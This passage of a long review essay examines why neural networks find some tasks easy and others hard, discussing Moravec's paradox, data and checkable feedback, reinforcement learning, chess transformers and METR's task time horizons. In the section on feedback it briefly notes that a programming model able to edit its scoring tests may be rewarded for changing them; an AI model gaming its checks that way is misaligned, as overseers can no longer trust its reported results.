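Some of the early failure came from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. The official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work the game out again before each move. OpenAI ran the same model with settings that kept its reasoning and summarised the older parts, and it scored 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is almost five times the official score, but OpenAI says the two settings only tripled the score, so the tests must have differed in some other way.

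In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the new model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward whatever notes it selects, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves its internal reasoning between moves. The Standard score is fairer for comparing companies, but I would use the higher score to judge whether a network can learn these games, since a person also remembers what they were thinking a move ago.

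ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote down the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of each game's state, so it did not learn the games by developing a feel for them. Claude Opus 5 had already begun translating games into algebra.

Targeted training may also have helped, because companies knew the format by then. Opus 5 beat its predecessor by much less on Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way.

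The games only partly test Moravec's view. ARC Prize designs them to require only very basic knowledge, such as what an object is, and some psychologists think people are born with much of that knowledge. If so, evolution prepared people for these games, yet AI's weakness at them disappeared within six months. But players need time to learn a game, as Alberto says, and can often state the rule afterwards, so playing is partly deliberate. Seeing the board was not the difficulty either, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness hand-made for it, but 0% on an unfamiliar one. The quick improvement mainly counts against the broader belief that whatever people find easy must be hard for AI.

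### Weaknesses that lasted

Perception is a fairer test. In September 2026, Rasheed and colleagues compared GPT-6 Astra with people on difficult benchmarks where the leading systems still had room to improve.

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems with pictures | 92.5 | 78.7 |
| Understanding documents and charts | 92.8 | 89.3 |
| Reading text in images | 98.1 | 98.0 |
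| Spatial relations in two dimensions | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Spatial relations in three dimensions | 89.6 | 94.1 |
| Telling similar things apart | 86.1 | 96.5 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Recognition | 77.0 | 98.9 |
| Finding a described object in a 3D scene | 73.8 | 95.0 |

The order is close to what Moravec would have expected. The model does better than people at charts and written mathematics, which people invented, but worse at recognising things and finding its way around a scene. The human scores come from different people on different tests, so small differences between the gaps mean little.

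Reading is an especially useful test because fluent adults do it effortlessly, yet writing is only about five thousand years old, so selection has had little time to adapt people to it. If effortlessness itself made a skill hard to copy, AI systems should lag at reading as they do at recognition. But all six systems that Rasheed and colleagues tested scored at least 93% on reading.

Other results fit the evolutionary view less well. Judging spatial relations in a flat picture must draw on very old abilities, yet the model matches people at it. Interpreting microscope slides is a recent skill, but the model scored 23.8 on microscopy and pathology, against 82.0 for people. Defenders of the view could attribute that gap to pathologists' use of ancient abilities for telling shapes apart, but reading uses those abilities too. If defenders can treat the same abilities as decisive for pathology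 and irrelevant for reading, the view doesn't predict much.

Counting is the best-documented weakness that lasted through 2026. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) contains 2,876 visual questions, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. It includes only questions that three people, working independently, all answered correctly. GPT-6 Astra, the best of eight models, solved 65.6% of the questions overall and 27.5% of the counting questions, even though it needed only one correct answer in three attempts.

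The same model scored 82.7 on counting in Rasheed and colleagues' comparison. The scores probably differ mainly because Su and colleagues removed questions that models had already mastered. Their result shows that there are still plenty of pictures in which people can easily count the objects and the best models cannot. Because those questions were removed, it doesn't show how often a model miscounts in ordinary use.

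The evolutionary view is least able to explain the order in which networks improved. They became good at labelling photographs around 2012, long before any of them could do serious mathematics. Erdil can answer that useful performance is not the same as human performance, and that recognition is still well short of the human level on hard pictures. That is fair, but evolution still gives no reason why networks should have made their first great advance in recognition, because people's ability to recognise an object is about as old as their ability to judge its distance or reach out and grasp it.

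## The view that data and checkable feedback decide

Neural networks became good at recognising objects around 2012, soon after researchers put together ImageNet. The version used for an annual contest had about 1.2 million photographs, each with a label that people had checked. Nobody had a collection of robot movements on that scale. This suggests that a task becomes easy for a network, in the sense that training finds a solution, when examples are plentiful or when a computer can check answers with little computation. This explanation doesn't involve brains or natural selection, and it applies whether or not people find the task intuitive.

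An example contains the answer, so somebody or something must already be able to do the task. A check shows only whether an attempt succeeded, but it still works when nobody knows how to succeed. AlphaZero learned from such checks and became better at chess than any human without seeing a human game.

### Filling the gaps between examples

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, argue that networks succeed by dense sampling, or learning from so many varied examples that almost every new case falls between familiar ones. To illustrate this, they trained a network of about 180,600 weights to predict the height of a sine wave, a curve that rises and falls in a repeating pattern, at a given x. The 10,000 training points all had x between −5 and 5. Within that range, the network predicted new points as well as the formula for the wave does. Outside it, the predictions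 were poor because the network hadn't learned that the wave repeats.

Someone who knows the formula does better than the network when the whole curve is a sine wave, because they can predict it anywhere. Hasson and colleagues then tried a curve that was a sine wave only between −5 and 5 and wandered arbitrarily on either side. After training on 30,000 points between −15 and 15, the same network predicted new points across that whole range, while the sine formula worked only in the middle. They think the real world is more like the wandering curve, because no short formula describes a face or a conversation.

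Hasson and colleagues' main example is FaceNet, a face-recognition network that Google trained on 200 million photographs of 8 million people. It scored 95% to 99% on common tests and could tell apart people who were not in its training photographs. They add that the same network would do worse on East Asian faces if Google had trained it only on Western ones.

This view overlaps with the structural view. Hasson and colleagues say that dense sampling only works in a structured world, and they cite Zhang and colleagues' random labels as a case where it fails. They also think brains learn by dense sampling, so they accept one kind of resemblance between brains and networks. The data view's distinctive claim is that if two tasks both have structure a network can use, the one with more examples or answers that are easier to check should become easy first.

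When people wrote programs by hand, computers could take over a task if someone could spell out the procedure. In a November 2025 post quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), Karpathy says he thinks the best predictor of whether a neural network can take over a task is whether a computer can verify the result, because then the network can practise. To practise, the network must be able to start again after each attempt and make a great many attempts, and each one must be scored automatically. Chess meets all three conditions, while running a school meets none, since nobody can rerun a school year and people disagree about what counts as a good one.

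### Tasks for which people have no intuition

If the data view is right, networks should also be good at tasks that nobody can do at a glance, given enough examples.

Finding the shape of a single folded protein in a laboratory can take months or years. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind described a network trained to predict these shapes, using the public archive of about 170,000 known structures. They entered it in a 2020 contest that tested predictions against structures laboratories had found but not yet published. Its typical error in placing the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best entry's was 2.8. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and a 2024 version also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and other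 molecules.

But AlphaFold did not rely on dense sampling alone, since its 170,000 examples are few by the standards of modern networks. It also receives the sequences of related proteins from other species. If a change at one position in the chain usually comes with a change at another, the two positions probably touch in the folded protein, because one change has to compensate for the other. Its designers also built facts about three-dimensional geometry into the network. AlphaFold therefore needed both the data and an inductive bias that suited the task.

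Weather forecasting has much more data, and feedback arrives every day. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam et al., 2023) introduced GraphCast, a network trained on 39 years of weather records. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and repeats this with its own predictions until it reaches ten days. GraphCast was more accurate than the leading physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures, such as the temperature at a given height after a given number of days. It needed less than a minute on one chip, while the physics-based forecast needs a supercomputer. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts produces that physics-based forecast and has run its own network alongside it since February 2025. The networks still depend on physics, because the weather records they are trained on come partly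 from a physical model that fills the gaps between observations.

Neural networks have learned to predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which doctors did not know was possible. Eye doctors use these photographs to look for disease and had no reason to guess the patient's sex from them. In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, Poplin and colleagues (2018) trained a network on photographs from 284,335 patients, using the sex and age in their records as labels. When one man and one woman were picked at random from a group of new patients, the network gave the man the higher score for "male" about 97% of the time. Its age estimates were off by about three and a quarter years on average.

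Korot and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with a different collection of photographs. Their network got the sex right for 87% of new patients from the same collection but only 79% of a small set from an eye hospital. If the network's success depends on dense sampling, its accuracy should drop in this way when new cases lie outside the range of the examples.

### Guessing the next piece of text

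In language, following a sentence is intuitive but predicting its exact continuation is not. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), 60 people read passages from the web one token at a time and guessed each next token. They saw the right answer after every guess, and 29% of their 18,530 guesses were right. GPT-3 got 56% right, and GPT-Neo-125M, a very small model even for 2022, did better than every participant.

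Practice barely helped. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still got only 26% to 32% right. But five hours is very little practice compared with a network's training. At that rate, a person would make about a million guesses in 10,000 hours, while large language models train on hundreds of billions of tokens or more.

Some of the gap came from the use of tokens, since people don't normally think about where a model would split a word. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may have outperformed people partly because they store more general knowledge.

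Training rewards language models for giving every token the right probability, which is not quite the same as picking the most likely one. Nobody can state 50,000 probabilities, so in a second experiment Shlegeris and colleagues had 54 people compare how likely the true next token was with how likely alternatives generated by GPT-2 were. If only three tokens were possible, and a person thought the other two were half as likely and a quarter as likely as the correct one, that person would be giving the correct token a probability of 1/(1 + ½ + ¼), or 57%. By this measure, too, people did worse than the smallest version of GPT-2. The estimate is rough, because people are bad at stating probabilities and some found the scoring hard to understand.

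People still wrote much more coherent text than GPT-2 did. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to consider everything someone else might have written. So language models learned conversation, which people find intuitive, by training on a task that people are bad at. The models in this test are now old, but I know of no reason to think that people have caught up, since the larger GPT-J-6B predicted text clearly better than GPT-Neo-125M in the same paper.

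### Tables of mixed measurements

For a long time, neural networks did badly on tables whose columns hold different kinds of information, such as a customer's age, income and postcode. Such tables are the most common kind of data in business and science. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux compared methods on 45 of them in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* (2022). Collections of decision trees still did best when each table had about 10,000 training rows.

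A decision tree makes a prediction from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the income above 30,000?" In the most successful tree methods, each new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. Trees suit tables, where a column often matters on its own and the outcome may jump at a threshold. Ordinary networks tend to learn smooth functions, and useless columns harm their predictions more than those of trees.

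A defender of the similarity explanation could have cited this weakness as support, since people have no intuition for tables either. On the data view, networks were weak on tables because each table has its own columns and usually only a few thousand rows, so there was no equivalent of ImageNet or the web to learn from.

Hollmann and colleagues removed that obstacle in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025). They generated around 130 million artificial tables, each with its own hidden rules linking the columns, and trained a transformer called TabPFN on them. Given a real table, TabPFN uses the labelled rows to predict the missing labels without changing its weights. On tables with up to 10,000 rows, it predicted categories better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods did after four hours of tuning. A version released later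 in 2025 handles up to 50,000 rows, though trees remain a sensible choice for larger tables. The main change between 2022 and 2025 was in the supply of examples, as tables did not become any more intuitive for people.

### How checks raised mathematics and programming

Mathematics and programming are deliberate tasks, and neural networks were poor at them for years. The networks improved quickly once companies began training language models by reinforcement learning, which means letting a model make attempts and rewarding the ones that succeed.

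In a common version, the model receives a problem and writes 16 attempts at it, which differ because the model chooses its tokens partly at random. A program checks only the final answers, so nobody has to mark the individual steps. Each attempt gets a reward, r, of 1 if its answer matches the correct one and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes the tokens in each attempt more or less likely in proportion to r − r̄, where r̄ is the average reward for the 16 attempts. If four attempts are right, r̄ is 0.25, so r − r̄ is +0.75 for each right attempt and −0.25 for each wrong one.

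This only works if the model sometimes succeeds. If each attempt has a 10% chance of being right, at least one of the 16 will be right 81% of the time. If each has a 0.1% chance, at least one will be right only 1.6% of the time. When all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Language models therefore need to learn from human text first, since it contains many worked solutions. AlphaZero could skip this step because some games of chess end in checkmate even when both sides move at random.

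The company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it had trained a model in this way without giving it worked solutions at that stage. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Karpathy wrote in a review of the year 2025, quoted in Willison (2025), that models trained on automatic rewards began to break problems into intermediate calculations without anyone showing them how.

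Programming works similarly, except that the check is running the program on test cases. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (El-Kishky and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the ratings of three models on Codeforces, a programming contest site. GPT-4o, which had no training of this kind, was rated 808. The reasoning models o1 and o3 were rated 1,673 and 2,724, and o3's rating was higher than those of 99.8% of the human contestants.

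FrontierMath is a more recent example. When Epoch AI launched the benchmark's hardest tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra solved 98%. Epoch had corrected the set in between and cut it from 50 problems to 43, but that can explain very little of the rise. These problems can take specialists days, so the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks are suited only to what people do at a glance.

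It also fits the data view suspiciously well, because every FrontierMath problem has an answer that a program can check. Karpathy has remarked that benchmarks are almost always checkable, since otherwise nobody could score them. Tasks with no agreed right answer, such as writing a moving eulogy, rarely appear on benchmarks, so it is hard to measure how far networks lag on the tasks where the data view predicts they should.

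### Chess without trying out moves

Chess allows a closer comparison with human intuition, because psychologists have studied how masters see good moves. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) cites an estimate that a master learns to recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns over about 10,000 hours of practice. Recognising these patterns lets the master see a good move before calculating anything. Kahneman and Klein accept the psychologist Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition".

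Ordinary chess programs choose moves by searching through huge numbers of possible continuations. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested whether a network could learn to judge moves well without searching. They took 10 million games people had played on the website Lichess and had Stockfish, the strongest chess program, spend 0.05 seconds on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning after a given move. They then trained a 16-layer transformer to predict Stockfish's estimate from the position and the move alone.

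The network scores each legal move, and an ordinary program plays the one with the highest score. The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess and solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. It could not have memorised most of the solutions, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data.

The result has some qualifications. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so the network makes about 30 passes to choose each move. It also needed Stockfish's help to finish some games it had nearly won, because it rated several moves as equally winning and switched between them without making progress. Against other programs its rating was only 2,299, perhaps because programs exploit its occasional blunders more reliably than people do.

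Other networks need only one pass. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes BT4, a 15-layer network from the Leela Chess Zero project that rates all the moves at once. Used this way, it won all five games against a human player rated above 2,100. That was a small test against someone well below grandmaster level, but *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) reports that a related network recognised a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side cannot break down, and found the only move that saved the game.

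This supports Sutskever's expectation that a fairly shallow network could do what a master does at a glance. Ruoss and colleagues also tested smaller networks, all about the same size. Those with two or four layers solved at most 55% of the puzzles, while those with 8, 16 or 32 layers all solved about 80%. A network with many layers may still compute a few moves ahead internally, so "without search" means only that no outside program tries out moves for it.

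The network's intuition came from far more positions than a master sees. Someone who spent 10,000 hours on chess and looked at a new position every ten seconds would see 3.6 million. The network trained on about 530 million, each with Stockfish's evaluation of every legal move.

It is also unclear how well such intuition carries over to unfamiliar positions. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a weaker network of the same size and entered it in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third out of six at ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces in the starting position. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, it came last, although 96% of its moves were still legal. So it had learned the rules well enough to usually make legal moves in unfamiliar positions,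 but its ability to choose good moves depended much more on the position being familiar.

The same network did about as well at Chess960 as at ordinary chess when it played people and programs on Lichess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also lose some strength when the starting position is unfamiliar, because they rely on memorised openings. Stockfish loses much less because it searches the same way from any position.

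### What people need for reliable intuition

Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuition is often wrong, while Klein had studied experts whose intuition was remarkably good. They agreed that people develop reliable intuition only in surroundings regular enough to provide valid cues, and only with enough practice and feedback to learn them.

Nurses caring for newborns could sometimes tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. They couldn't at first say how, but interviews uncovered the signs they were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. Share traders get just as much practice, but their intuition deserves less trust, because if public information could predict the price of a share, the price would already reflect it.

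Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. A bad check can mislead a network too. If a programming model can edit the tests that score it, training may reward it for changing the tests instead of fixing the program.

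These conditions are close to what networks need. Comparing the two task by task shows why the tasks networks find easy only partly overlap with the ones humans do intuitively.

| Task | Are there valid cues? | What people learn from | What networks learn from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a friend's face | Yes | Daily practice | Labelled photographs |
| Telling sex from a retinal photograph | Yes | No practice | Medical records |
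| Choosing a chess move | Yes | Years of games | Millions of games, or play against themselves |
| Predicting share prices | Very few | Constant feedback | Long price records |

On this account, people lack an intuition about retinal photographs because nobody practises on them, not because the task is unsuited to a brain. Human intuition and network ability would then overlap because both depend on an environment with regular patterns and plenty of practice. People and networks would both need to learn from experience, but they could differ in nearly everything else.

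### Tasks that plentiful data did not make easy

The claim that a network can learn any checkable task is not true in general. Factorising is checkable, and a computer can produce unlimited examples by multiplying primes, yet nobody has trained a network to factorise numbers hundreds of digits long. Bai and colleagues could also have given their transformers any number of multiplication problems with correct answers, but ordinary training still failed to teach them to multiply.

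Counting objects is a more difficult counterexample, since people can do it easily but it was among the weakest skills of the leading models in late 2026. A program can draw millions of pictures of eggs in trays and record exactly how many each one contains. If easily produced examples and checks were enough, counting should have been among the first visual skills that networks mastered.

A defender of the data view can reply that drawings of eggs are not photographs, or that companies have not put much effort into counting. Either could be true, but the view becomes difficult to test if it only applies when the examples are of the right kind and someone has tried hard enough. Effort is also a confounding factor in mathematics and programming, which companies chose to work on partly because customers pay for them.

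The view is therefore a better guide to which learnable tasks networks will improve at soonest than to which tasks are learnable, because learnability also depends on the structure of the task.

### People learn from much less

The most serious difficulty for this view is that people become good at intuitive tasks with far less data than neural networks do. Kahneman and Klein note that a child does not need thousands of examples to tell dogs from cats. ImageNet's contest version has nearly 1,300 photographs for each category. FaceNet trained on 8 million people's faces, while Hasson and colleagues estimate that a person knows about 5,000 faces.

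The difference is even larger in language. Warstadt and colleagues, who run a competition to train language models on as much text as a child might encounter, write in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023) that children can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, while large language models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as much.

Part of the gap between children and networks comes from counting only the last few examples a child sees but all of a network's training. By the age of two, a child who has been awake for twelve hours a day has spent over 30 million seconds seeing things move, turn and disappear behind other things. When someone then points at a cat and names it, the child only has to attach a word to something already familiar. Similarly, once trained, the network FaceNet can recognise a person it was not trained on from one earlier photograph,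 because it has already learned how faces vary.

*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong et al., 2024) tested how much a network could learn from one child's experience. The network trained on 61 hours of video from a camera that the child wore at times between the ages of six months and two years, along with the words that people spoke nearby. It learned to match words to what was in view. Given a word and four pictures, it chose the right picture 62% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. A network trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web scored 67% on the same test. So a small part of one child's experience was enough for a network to learn some common words, though a two-year-old understands far more than this network learned.

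Early experience is a weaker reply for language, because the 100 million words already cover a whole childhood. Children also see what people are talking about and can ask questions, which makes each word more informative, but blind children learn to speak fluently too. Evolution may well have given people a suitable inductive bias or a better learning procedure, but then something other than the amount of data makes language easy for them.

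Plentiful data can therefore explain why a network is good at faces and conversation without explaining why a person is, since a person needs only a few examples.

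## Does difficulty for people predict difficulty for networks?

All the explanations so far assume that difficulty for people and difficulty for networks are related in some way, but nobody has checked this on a fair sample of tasks. Narayanan raises this objection to Moravec in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. A proper test would take a sample of tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for AI, and plot the results. AI researchers argue from the tasks that interest them. Soccer interests them because it is hard for AI, but people show that it can be done. Web search interests them because it is hard for people, so a machine that does it well is very useful. Hardly anyone discusses tasks that are easy for both people and AI, such as measuring how bright an image is, or hard for both, such as predicting hit songs.

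The table below sorts eight tasks in this way. All but the photograph are Narayanan's examples.

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is; playing tic-tac-toe; naming the animal in a clear photograph | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting share prices; predicting hit songs; reading an undeciphered script |

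Coding easy as 0 and hard as 1 gives a correlation of (3 × 3 − 1 × 1)/(4 × 4) = +0.5 across all eight tasks, so the tasks that are hard for people tend to be hard for AI. Without the six tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, only soccer and web search remain, and the correlation is −1. The +0.5 is no more trustworthy than the −1, because anyone could add examples to any cell of the table.

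The same criticism applies to the opposite claim, that networks excel at what people find intuitive. Its supporters usually contrast faces, speech and conversation with long multiplication. They leave out tidying an unfamiliar kitchen, which is easy for people but hard for robots, and predicting the shape of a protein, which a network does well but nobody can do at a glance. Either claim could still be true, but a list of striking examples can't support it.

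### Human working time and success at software tasks

METR, a research organisation, has collected the most evidence on how difficulty for people compares with difficulty for models, though mainly for computer work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Picking out a particular type of file from four file names takes a person three seconds, fixing a bug in the input to a simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. Each model attempted each task about eight times.

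For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve relating its chance of success, p, to the time t that the task takes people:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here h is the model's time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time, and β measures how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. With METR's average β of roughly 0.6, o3 would have a 35% chance of success on a task that takes people twice that long and an 80% chance on one that takes them about 22 minutes.

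The time people needed for a task accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rate. The models most often succeeded on tasks that people finish in seconds, which is at least consistent with the performance claim.

But the tasks took people anywhere from one second to 30 hours, and a wide range makes prediction easier. Age predicts height well among people aged 1 to 40, but hardly at all among those aged 30 to 40. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found something similar in METR's later set of 228 tasks. They estimated how hard each task was for AI from the results of 26 systems, then fitted a flexible curve relating that difficulty to human time. Longer tasks were harder overall, but the curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so within that range human time barely predicted which tasks a model would fail.

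Other features of a task clearly matter too. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if success depended only on how long a task takes people and on a model's general ability, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would have been all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%. For example, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

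How long a task takes also depends on which people METR times. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a codebase's maintainers to fix the same problems. The models' results matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers', probably because the models were also new to the code. Models also did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those in a changing environment, than on tidier tasks that took people just as long.

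By 2026 the best models were succeeding at nearly all the test tasks, which left too few failures to compare with how long the tasks take people. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

### A wider range of work

Difficulty for people predicts difficulty for networks much less well outside software. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) gave 41 language models versions of more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. People with experience of the work judged whether a manager would accept the results without changes, and overall they thought a manager would accept 60%.

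When tasks took people ten times as long, the models' success rate fell only slightly, from 60% to about 53%. With METR's average β, it would fall from 60% to 17%. In roughly half of the occupational groups, Mertens and colleagues could not detect any effect of time.

Part of this difference may come from how the studies measured time. METR timed most of its workers, whereas Mertens and colleagues asked evaluators to estimate how long each task takes. People's guesses are often wrong, and random errors in them make any real relation look flatter.

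This is the closest thing to the fair sample that Narayanan asks for, but Mertens and colleagues first used GPT-4 to remove every task on which a language model seemed unlikely to save at least 10% of a worker's time. That excluded purely physical work, and with it most of the tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, so we can't use the sample to test whether Moravec was right about them.

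### The same two minutes at a screen

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies the method to nine existing benchmarks. The best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on programming, science questions and contest mathematics. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen or a web browser.

OSWorld, one of the benchmarks METR used, consists of simple computer tasks. Epoch AI notes that people typically take about 112 seconds per task and succeed 73% of the time, while the best systems at the time it wrote scored a little over 40%. By METR's formula, a model with a horizon of 100 minutes should complete more than 95% of two-minute tasks. The time people need for a task therefore can't predict its difficulty for models across domains, even if it does within one.

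Poor tools may explain part of the gap. OSWorld found that 75% of failures came from inaccurate mouse clicks. But models did about as badly on WebArena, a set of web tasks where they could read a page's underlying text instead of looking at a screenshot.

The size of the gap is uncertain. METR had only overall scores for the computer-use tasks, so it had to assume that success falls as steeply with the time a task takes people as it does in software. *BRIDGE* (2026) criticises METR's cross-domain estimates for relying on strong assumptions about how each benchmark is built. But the estimated gap is a factor of 40, so even a large error would leave a gap. The scores are from 2025, and METR found that the horizon for computer use was growing about as fast as the one for software, roughly two years behind it.

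There are exceptions in both directions. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that AI fails at some simple spatial reasoning or intuitive physics tasks that take people very little time, while it can quickly do some things that would take people an extremely long time.

### Why a long task is not the same as a deliberate one

The time a task takes people is a poor measure of how much deliberate thought it needs, so METR's results are weaker evidence about how networks handle deliberate thought than they are often taken to be. Sorting a thousand holiday photographs by who is in them takes an hour or more, even though people recognise each person at a glance. Working out 17 × 6 requires deliberate thought but takes only a few seconds. Task time also includes reading the instructions, typing, waiting for a program to finish and learning somebody else's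 code.

METR leaves out work like the photographs. It counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Its longest tasks are more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem. As these tasks get longer, they have more steps that depend on each other and more chances to make a mistake.

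A longer video doesn't necessarily add steps to answering a question about it. On one benchmark, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes. METR also ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions for which people had marked the relevant parts of each video, and found no clear relation between the length of those parts and success. People can also skip ahead, so the length of a video isn't a good measure of how long a person needs to answer.

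Intuitive tasks take a few seconds at most, so nearly all of METR's range of task lengths covers deliberate tasks. Only the 66 shortest tasks, which take between one and 30 seconds, could include intuitive ones. Kwa and colleagues found a jump in success between these and tasks longer than a minute, as the performance claim would predict. But they wrote the short tasks separately, as single steps, and some of them are multiple-choice, so the jump could come from the format.

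Comparing tasks of similar length gives a better measure of effort. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, gave 120 people short stories with the middle missing and asked which of two explanations fitted better. In one story, Alec works at a Renaissance fair, and at the end "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The right answer is that his phone rang during a performance. Arthur measured how long people took on each of the 160 stories and how many tokens seven reasoning models wrote before answering.

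After controlling for text length, the correlation between the time people took and the number of tokens models used ranged from 0.23 to 0.55, depending on the model. This means that one quantity accounted for about 5% to 30% of the variation in the other. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, reached a correlation of 0.20 when told to think step by step. There was not enough evidence to conclude that DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, did reliably better.

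People and models agreed more closely on which stories were hard, with a correlation of 0.67 between their accuracies. But on stories that at least three quarters of the models got wrong, people chose the official answer only 49% of the time, no better than chance. Some of those stories may be ambiguous or have a wrong official answer, which would make both people and models do badly on them even if they had nothing else in common.

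Arthur was following up work by de Varda and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that, across seven kinds of task, reasoning models write more on problems that take people longer. Critics replied that this doesn't show that models and brains follow the same procedure, and one doubted that written reasoning measures effort at all. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) accepts that token counts are a coarse measure of effort, because a model may do more computation inside its layers for some tokens than for others.

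### Failures on questions that people find easy

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 language models released between 2020 and 2023 on addition, anagrams, geography, science and small editing tasks. They scored each question by the percentage of ordinary people expected to get it wrong. Nearly all the models got fewer answers right as this percentage rose, though they sometimes failed where people would not expect them to.

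But the models still made mistakes at almost every level of difficulty. Even at the easiest level, none of Meta's LLaMA models answered 60% of the questions correctly. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. Zhou and colleagues describe models that could add 50-digit numbers but failed when told to "Add 3913 and 92", and got the same sum right when it was written differently.

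Mohsenvand's test showed that these results no longer hold, at least for arithmetic. Newer studies of exam questions find a different mismatch, with models succeeding where people struggle. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models questions whose difficulty for real students was known. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean that the questions had the same order of difficulty for people and models. The third column covers the third of the questions that were hardest for students and gives the share that more than 90% of the models got right. The last column covers the easiest third and gives the share that most models got wrong.

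| Exam | Correlation of difficulty | Hard for students, easy for models | Easy for students, hard for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 32.2% | 1.3% |

So most models could answer the questions students found easy, but a question being hard for students was a much weaker sign that models would get it wrong. The medical exam is the extreme case, partly because students find it hard to remember thousands of facts that appear many times in a language model's training data. The correlation is also low because nearly all the models got three quarters of the medical questions right, so there was little variation in difficulty to predict.

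The last column is close to zero partly because examiners chose the questions. They look for questions that separate good students from weak ones, so they have no reason to include tasks like Su and colleagues' counting pictures. Li and colleagues' result is therefore no evidence that such tasks are rare.

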